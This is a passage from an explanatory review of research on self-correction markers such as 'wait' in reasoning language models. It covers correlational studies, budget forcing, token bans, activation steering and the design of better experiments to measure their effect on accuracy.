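Differences in difficulty can also distort the pooled lift for self-correction. When Nyandwi and colleagues grouped the image traces by the judge's rating of how complex the reasoning was, the lift at three levels was 21.9, 28.1 and 39.8 points, all higher than the pooled 20.1. This matches the first invented case, although the complexity ratings describe the trace as well as the question.

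A better test compares attempts at the same question. The researchers had two versions of Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned one, solve 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each. If 5 of 6 attempts with self-correction were right and 1 of 2 without it, that problem would contribute 0.83 − 0.50 = +0.33. The averages were:

| Behavior | Reasoning version | Instruction-tuned version |
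|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | +0.27 | +0.08 |
| Admitting uncertainty | +0.01 | −0.09 |

On the same problem, the reasoning model was right 27 percentage points more often when it corrected itself. A similar test on questions with images gave +0.15 for a reasoning model and +0.06 for its instruction-tuned counterpart. Early mistakes should have lowered these figures, so the figures are some of the best evidence that reasoning models are right more often when they correct themselves.

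These results don't prove that the corrections caused the success. Errors may be easier to notice in an attempt that is already going well. The judge had the correct answer, so it may also have recognized revisions more readily when they worked. The average for the reasoning model covers only the 132 problems on which some attempts contained self-correction and others didn't.

### Recovery after errors

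If self-correction works, it should help most after a failure. Nyandwi and colleagues calculated a recovery rate, the share of right answers among traces in which the judge had found at least one failure. On MATH-500, the rate was 40.8% for reasoning models and 17.8% for the others, but on the logic questions in LogiQA2, it was 11.1% for reasoning models and 24.5% for the others. The researchers suggest that quickly recognizing an argument's structure helps on those questions.

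Among traces with a failure, those with self-correction had a recovery rate 39 points higher than those without, about three times self-correction's pooled lift on text questions. We would expect this from the second invented case. But the failures include "lucky guesses", right answers reached by wrong reasoning, which all count as recoveries. Self-correction appeared in 46% of lucky guesses on text questions, compared with 24% of soundly reasoned traces. Some of the 39 points may therefore come from models that reached the right answer without repairing their reasoning.

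### A weaker link in larger models

The link between self-correction and accuracy was weaker in larger models. For Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images, the accuracy lift associated with self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. Self-correction remained common, appearing in 64.0% of the smallest reasoning model's traces and 61.3% of the largest one's.

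Part of the decline comes from combining reasoning and instruction-tuned models at each size. At 2 billion parameters, the reasoning model produced about 93% of the traces with self-correction and 27% of the traces without it. It was also 18 points more accurate than the instruction-tuned model. Even if self-correction had no connection to success in either model, the combined traces with self-correction would therefore be about 12 points more accurate than those without. At 32 billion parameters, where the two models were almost equally accurate, this difference would be only about 1 point.

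Subtracting these amounts leaves a fall from about 18 points to about 5, so the decline seems real but smaller than reported. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer to correct. The mistakes that remain may also be harder to notice, as the "Error Depth Hypothesis" predicts.

The team also examined the visible responses of seven frontier models to the GPQA-Diamond questions. Responses with self-correction were right 76.3% of the time, and those without it 62.2%. This is limited evidence about closed models, because the analysis leaves out hidden traces and doesn't compare attempts at the same question.

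In a small experiment, the team told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on another set of mathematics questions. More doubt evidently did not help by itself, although such an instruction also changes other parts of a trace.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams compared attempts at the same problem, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found lower accuracy with a shift, while Nyandwi and colleagues found higher accuracy with self-correction. One reason is that they counted different events. If a model changes "3 × 4 = 14" to "3 × 4 = 12", Nyandwi and colleagues would count a self-correction. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told their human annotators not to count minor arithmetic fixes, which excludes many of the simplest successful corrections. The shifts that remain are mostly cases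 where a model abandons one method for another, which is more likely when it is stuck. Even with these instructions, pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as a shift.

Nyandwi and colleagues also used different models, mostly finished ones, and allowed them at least 8,192 tokens, more than ten times the limit in the other study. In their results, the link on the same question was over three times as strong in the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B as in the instruction-tuned one, which suggests that reasoning training matters. But the link was still positive in the instruction-tuned version, so a lack of reasoning training probably can't explain the negative results by itself.

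The judges also had different information. Nyandwi and colleagues gave theirs the correct answer, which could have made self-correction look more useful. The judge prompt that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro printed contains the problem and the trace but not the correct answer. Neither team applied both definitions to the same traces, which would show how much each difference matters. For now, the two results are compatible, because small corrections can be associated with right answers even if wholesale changes of method are associated with wrong ones.

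### Right answers overturned

Self-correction can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Liu and colleagues had seen this in base models, as a form of superficial self-reflection. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, calls it an "Oops Moment" and describes it as prevalent in its own reinforcement learning run with Qwen2.5-32B. In one example, the model had the right answer but then wrote "Wait, let me double check", added conditions that weren't part of the problem, and reached the wrong answer, 15. In another, it wrote "However, re-examining the problem" and changed a right answer to a wrong one, 17.

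Fully trained reasoning models seem to correct wrong answers more often than they abandon right ones. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied 3,427 mathematics traces from each of eight open-weight reasoning models. A language model marked every line that contained a possible final answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks to be correct. The researchers called the text between one marked answer and the next a reflection, then checked whether the answer had changed.

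More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer or replaced one correct answer with another. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, so the models must have corrected more wrong answers than they abandoned right ones. The reflections used between 17% and 48% of all tokens.

The 2% figure makes repairs seem rarer than they are because it is a share of all reflections, including those that follow a correct answer. Suppose a model solves 100 problems, gets 80 right at its first answer and reflects three times on each. If it repairs 3 of the 20 wrong answers, only 1% of its 300 reflections are repairs, but it has corrected 15% of its errors. Kang and colleagues also left out everything before the first answer, including any "wait" that led the model to correct a mistake before giving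 that answer.

They found more reflections on easier sets of problems, where the first answer also came earlier. Pooling easy and hard problems could therefore make these late checks look more helpful than they are, which is the opposite of the bias in the first invented case. The direction of the bias from difficulty depends on which part of the trace researchers count.

To measure what the late checks contribute, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first possible answer and stop Qwen3-8B there. On MATH-500, this saved 49% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 94.4%, which more than doubled the share of wrong answers. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. Some of these losses may come from the detector stopping too early, so they don't measure the value of reflection exactly.

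Reflections may also help indirectly, as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on traces cut at different points, from after the first answer to after the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, almost entirely because their first answers were better. Including more traces with successful corrections did not make the models better at correcting themselves. After a wrong answer, their next answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time.

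Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after this training. First answers became 7.7 points more accurate in one model and 4.6 points in the other, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

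## What happens when markers are added, banned or strengthened

Hard questions and early mistakes affect both how often a model writes "wait" and how often it is right, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that the word affects accuracy. To test for an effect, researchers add the word, block it or change the activations behind it, then compare results on the same questions. Most of these experiments use open-weight models.

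### Adding "Wait" when the model tries to stop

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. They used a method called budget forcing to control how long the resulting model, s1-32B, reasoned. The software shortens a trace by inserting the token that ends it, and lengthens one by blocking that token whenever the model is about to write it, adding "Wait" and letting the model continue.

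In one example, s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After the added "Wait", it reread the question, spelled the word out again and found three.

On AIME 2024, budget forcing raised accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.6%, and on MATH-500 from 92.6% to 93.0%. The AIME gain leveled off by the time the software had blocked the model from stopping six times. Blocking it too many times sent it into repetitive loops.

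In a more informative test, Muennighoff and colleagues blocked two of the model's attempts to stop and varied only what the software added. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Added after each blocked stop | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model allowed to stop | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
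| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Making the model continue without adding a word lowered its score on two of the three tests, so extra text alone did not help. Adding "Wait" led the model to solve 14 more MATH-500 problems and 9 more GPQA-Diamond questions than continuing with nothing added. Most of that gain only offset the loss from preventing the model from stopping. Compared with letting the model stop, "Wait" gained one AIME problem and four GPQA-Diamond questions. "Hmm" matched "Wait" except on that one AIME problem. The comparison omits how much the model wrote after each word, so the runs may differ in length.

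Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, looked at what happened to individual answers. In s1-32B's published outputs, accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, because the model kept switching between answers to the same problem. Wu then added "Wait" to the finished responses of four other models on AIME 2024:

| Model | Right at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answer unchanged by the first "Wait" |
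|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

Each model tried the 30 problems three times, but Wu discarded one DeepSeek-V3 run because its output was nonsense. The largest gain, for the 72-billion-parameter model, was three more correct answers in 90 attempts. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote something like "Let's re-check this" and then repeated its solution. In 87% of cases, its response to the second "Wait" was a word-for-word copy of its response to the first. Raising the temperature reduced the copying but made most of the models less accurate.

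Wu also points out a problem with graphs that show accuracy rising with trace length. For s1-32B, most of that rise comes from the short end, where the software cuts the trace off and forces an early answer. Such a graph can slope upward even if adding "Wait" to lengthen traces doesn't improve accuracy.

Later results are mostly discouraging. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" to models distilled from R1 gave worse results than normal sampling in almost all cases. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a small Qwen3.5 model trained to reason within about 4,000 tokens wrote more after an added "Wait", but did not improve as models usually do with longer reasoning. s1-32B had learned from only 1,000 examples and may often have stopped too soon. Models with more reasoning training may already be better at stopping, so adding "Wait" would help them less.

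### Errors in the model's own text

"Wait" has a much larger effect when researchers place it right after a planted error. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 is, and the error was "The answer is 3". The model objected and gave the right answer when the error was in the user's message, but ended its response there when the error was its own.

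Tsui calls the difference the Self-Correction Blind Spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 20% when it is its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training or with their reasoning mode off, the average was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut this by 89.3%, to about 7%. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on Tsui's three sets of questions:

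| Condition | Trivial questions | Grade-school problems | Real errors from models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Error in the model's text | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Same, followed by "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Same, followed by "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

These models could usually correct the errors but didn't start doing so on their own. The choice of word also matters. "Wait" did 18 points better than "But" on the school problems, although both words make the model continue. All three words suggest an objection, so the table doesn't show how a neutral word would have done. Tsui also found blind spots of 52.5% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, both closed models.

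Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example contains no markers in five popular instruction-tuning datasets, but 30 in one large set of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. On the school problems, the model's accuracy after its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but its accuracy after the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall accounts for part of the reduction, because Tsui defines the blind spot as a ratio based on both accuracies.

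Llama's activations differ depending on whether an error is in its own text or the user's, and Tsui used this difference as a steering direction. When Llama's own text contained the error, steering the activations toward those for a user's error raised accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so the word must work in some other way. Tsui suggests that models learn during pretraining that a re-evaluation tends to follow such words.

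These large gains depend on the errors being planted. "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2% on planted errors, almost equal to R1's 90.8%. In Wu's test, where DeepSeek-V3 had made the mistakes itself, "Wait" raised its accuracy on AIME only from 28.3% to 30.0%. The AIME problems are harder, but Tsui also found direct evidence that models have difficulty catching their own mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8%. "Wait" can prompt a model to look again, but that won't help if the model can't recognize the error.

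### Banning the words

If self-correction depends on words like "wait", blocking them should make reasoning models less accurate. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, using a method called NoWait. Before the model chooses each token, NoWait replaces the scores of banned words with a large negative number. This makes their probability practically zero after softmax, so the model has to continue with something else.

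The researchers built the list of banned words from those that QwQ-32B used often on AIME 2025. It includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", as well as common words like "but", "now", "other" and "any". The software bans every token that contains a listed word, except for tokens like "Ohio" that the researchers exempted by hand. The experiment therefore blocks many ordinary words as well as the markers.

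The table gives accuracy before and after the ban, with the change in length in brackets. AMC 2023 is an easier contest than AIME.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (−28%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) |

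Wang and colleagues ran each test five times, so a two-point difference on AIME is three answers out of 150. These three models evidently didn't need the banned words to do well in mathematics. But some of the gains may not reflect better reasoning. The researchers counted a response as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before the model finished its trace, and a ban that shortens traces would prevent some of those failures.

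On four tests with questions about images, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking wrote 40% to 60% less and scored 1.8 to 7.3 points lower. QvQ-72B-Preview wrote 21% to 30% less and scored 0.1 to 4 points lower.

Distilled models lost more accuracy on hard problems. Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend more on these words because they learned to reason by imitating traces that contained them. The models' smaller size could be another reason, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus also has only 14 billion parameters and did fine. The conclusion fits the earlier experiment in which blocking nine words made two R1-distilled models less accurate.

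Checking can continue when the words are banned. Wang and colleagues compare two of Qwen3-32B's solutions to an AMC problem. Without the ban, the model kept proposing to check again or try another way, and derived essentially the same algebra five times. With the ban, it identified and discarded a false root, then tested its answer in both original equations. This is consistent with the model being able to check its work without announcing it, as the Qwen2.5 model did in the Countdown game.

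One pair of solutions can't show how often this happens, and the length of a trace is a poor measure of how many checks it contains. Kang and colleagues found that stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer cut token use on MATH-500 by 49%. NoWait cut token use in mathematics by only 13% to 31%, so many later checks probably survived, although the models and problems were different. Researchers could settle the question by having a judge count the re-checks and changed answers with and without the ban.

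### Strengthening a "surprise" feature

Kim and colleagues changed the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a distilled model, instead of adding or removing a word. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 32,768 features. They looked for features active mainly in conversation and near the start of sentences, and chose number 30939. A language model described it as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". The feature responds to words like "Oh!", and 65.7% of the passages that activated it were conversational.

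The researchers then had the model solve 1,024 Countdown puzzles. At every token, they added the feature's direction to the activations in the model's fifteenth layer, multiplied by a chosen strength:

| Strength | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| −10 | 23.8% |
| 0 (no steering) | 27.1% |
| +10 | 54.8% |

Positive steering made the model write more passages like "Wait, let me see" followed by another idea, while negative steering turned its traces into flat statements with little debate.

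Almost any change to the activations might have affected the model's behavior, so Kim and colleagues also steered with randomly chosen features. Random conversational features raised accuracy by about 4 points more than random non-conversational ones, and the surprise feature raised it much more than either. This is good evidence that the effect depends on which feature researchers strengthen.

Steering also increased checks of results by an average of 5.8 per puzzle, while backtracking, subgoals and working backward from the target each increased by less than one. A statistical model divided the gain into an indirect effect of 0.066 through these four behaviors and a direct effect of 0.228, so the behaviors accounted for less than a quarter of the total. The indirect effect was significant for checking, subgoals and working backward, but not for backtracking, the behavior closest to what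 "wait" usually signals. The rest of the gain could come from anything the four measures missed, including more attempts at the puzzle.

That possibility matters in Countdown, where a model can succeed by trying many combinations, each easy to check. The accuracy figures are not adjusted for trace length. Another feature that made the model try more combinations might have raised accuracy as much, even if it produced no sign of surprise.

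The results are also lopsided, with positive steering adding 28 points and negative steering removing only 3. In ordinary text, the feature is active on 0.016% of tokens, but the researchers strengthened it on every token. The experiment therefore shows what strong steering can do, but provides less evidence about what the feature contributes when the model works normally.

Results from one small model and one number game are limited evidence for a general claim. When Troitskii and colleagues strengthened a feature that makes "wait" more likely, their model solved fewer mathematics problems. Strengthening features linked to markers can help or harm performance, depending on the feature and the task.

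### Training on irrelevant traces

Researchers can also change the traces a model learns from. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on 30-by-30 grid mazes, pairing each maze with the search record of a different maze.

The A* algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h is the number of rows plus columns left to the goal, ignoring walls. If a cell at (3, 4) is 5 steps from the start and the goal is at (10, 8), then g is 5, h is 7 + 4 = 11, and their sum f is 16. The trace records the cell as "create 3 4 c5 c11". If the researchers attach this record to another maze, the cell may be inside a wall, and the numbers refer to the wrong start and goal.

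Models trained with correct traces did much better than models trained only on mazes and their solutions. Yet mismatched traces worked about as well as correct ones, and better on kinds of maze the models hadn't seen in training. So writing a trace helped even when its steps were wrong for the problem. This may be because it gives the model more computation before the answer, or because, as Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, a trace works like a helpful addition to the prompt.

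Other training experiments, however, suggest that the content and style of reasoning traces matter. In the Countdown experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, training on placeholder tokens did not work as well as training on traces with real backtracking. Kim and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on solutions written either as a conversation between several voices or as a monologue. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the models trained on conversations improved faster, especially early on.

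The maze models had never learned what people write after "wait", so their results can't show that the word's meaning is irrelevant in a model that has learned it.

### Continuing or starting again

After "wait", a model usually still has its earlier work in its input. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that earlier work hinders the model, using 400 rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase through pictures, the shapes of characters, their arrangement and similar sounds. Solving them often requires reinterpreting a clue.

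When 11 models explicitly noticed a conflict between a clue and their answer, they made no useful revision afterward in 33% to 67% of those traces. The models also discarded 8% to 60% of the better interpretations they found.

For two Qwen models, the researchers took traces that had reached a conflict with a wrong answer and continued them in four ways. They either kept or removed the earlier reasoning, and the model either made one attempt or made three independent attempts and then chose one. When they removed the reasoning, the model still received the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

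| Model and earlier reasoning | One attempt: wrong answer kept | One attempt: right answer | Three attempts: right answer found | Three attempts: right answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, kept | 34 of 60 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, removed | 15 of 60 | 11 | 16 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, kept | 21 of 44 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, removed | 4 of 44 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Removing the earlier reasoning made both models much more likely to give up a wrong answer, but they usually switched to another wrong one. Qwen 3.7 Plus dropped its original answer in 19 more cases but reached the right one in only 5 more. Given three attempts and no earlier reasoning, it found the right answer 16 times but failed to choose it in 6 of those cases.

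So a model's earlier text can keep it from correcting a mistake even after it has detected a conflict. But that text can also help, since removing it caused more errors when the models' answers had been right. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory. The numbers are small, and the three attempts used more tokens than a single attempt.

### Telling the explanations apart

Adding "Wait" can raise accuracy. The word itself may prompt the model to look for an error, the extra text may give it more computation, or the model may solve the problem a second time.

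A second attempt won't raise average accuracy by itself. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem are independent, each is right with probability p, and each new answer replaces the last. The chance of changing a wrong answer to a right one is (1 − p)p, and the chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one is p(1 − p). These are equal, so average accuracy doesn't change. If p is 0.4, both chances are 24% and accuracy stays at 40%. Accuracy rises only if the model does better on the second attempt than on the first, or has some way to select the right answer. The answer switching that Wu found in s1-32B looks a lot like replacement without a reliable way to choose.

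Planted errors are a special case because the first attempt is always wrong, so solving the problem again can only help. In Tsui's experiment, models reached 79.6% on the school problems after "Wait". In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, models solved 88% to 96% of such problems when there was no planted error. Much of Tsui's gain could therefore come from models starting over without finding the mistake. However, models could also start over after "But", and they reached only 61.1%, so the choice of word affected what came next.

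Extra computation alone is a less well-supported explanation for the gains from "Wait". s1-32B did no better on any of the three tests when the software kept it from stopping but added no text. This comparison is imperfect because the model had just reached a natural ending and may have had nothing sensible to write. A neutral word such as "Next," would make it easier to continue without suggesting an error. Kou and colleagues tried that comparison, but their judge couldn't identify revisions reliably.

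A fair comparison between a longer trace and independent attempts also requires equal computation. Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1-32B with majority voting over up to 64 attempts, and voting did worse. However, the attempts came from the original Qwen model, which had no reasoning training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of continuing the trace from the effect of training.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by dividing the same total budget among one, two, five or ten attempts. It counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which favors multiple attempts because a user wouldn't know which one to trust. Even so, newer models generally gained less from restarting and more from a single long run. Continuing therefore seems to help these models in a way that independent attempts don't, although the experiment doesn't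 test whether markers are responsible.

A stronger experiment would take traces at the point where the model wants to stop and compare five conditions:

| Condition | What it would help measure |
|---|---|
| Let the model stop | The accuracy of the original answer |
| Block the stop and add nothing | The effect of more text |
| Add "Next," | The effect of more text with a natural way to continue |
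| Add "Wait," | The additional effect of suggesting a problem |
| Start again without the earlier trace | The effect of an independent second attempt |

The last four conditions should use the same number of additional tokens. The questions should include both right and wrong first answers, and the researchers should report repaired and spoiled answers separately. Otherwise, a model that changes its answers at random will look good on questions it first got wrong. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also forced second attempts after right first answers, but they had no neutral cue for comparison.

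Bans and steering need their own controls. Researchers could ban neutral words that are as common as the markers, which would show how much of any change comes from disrupting the model's usual phrasing. For steering, they could compare the surprise feature with other features that lengthen the trace by the same amount. They could run this comparison in several models and on tasks where the model can't check each guess as easily as it can in Countdown.
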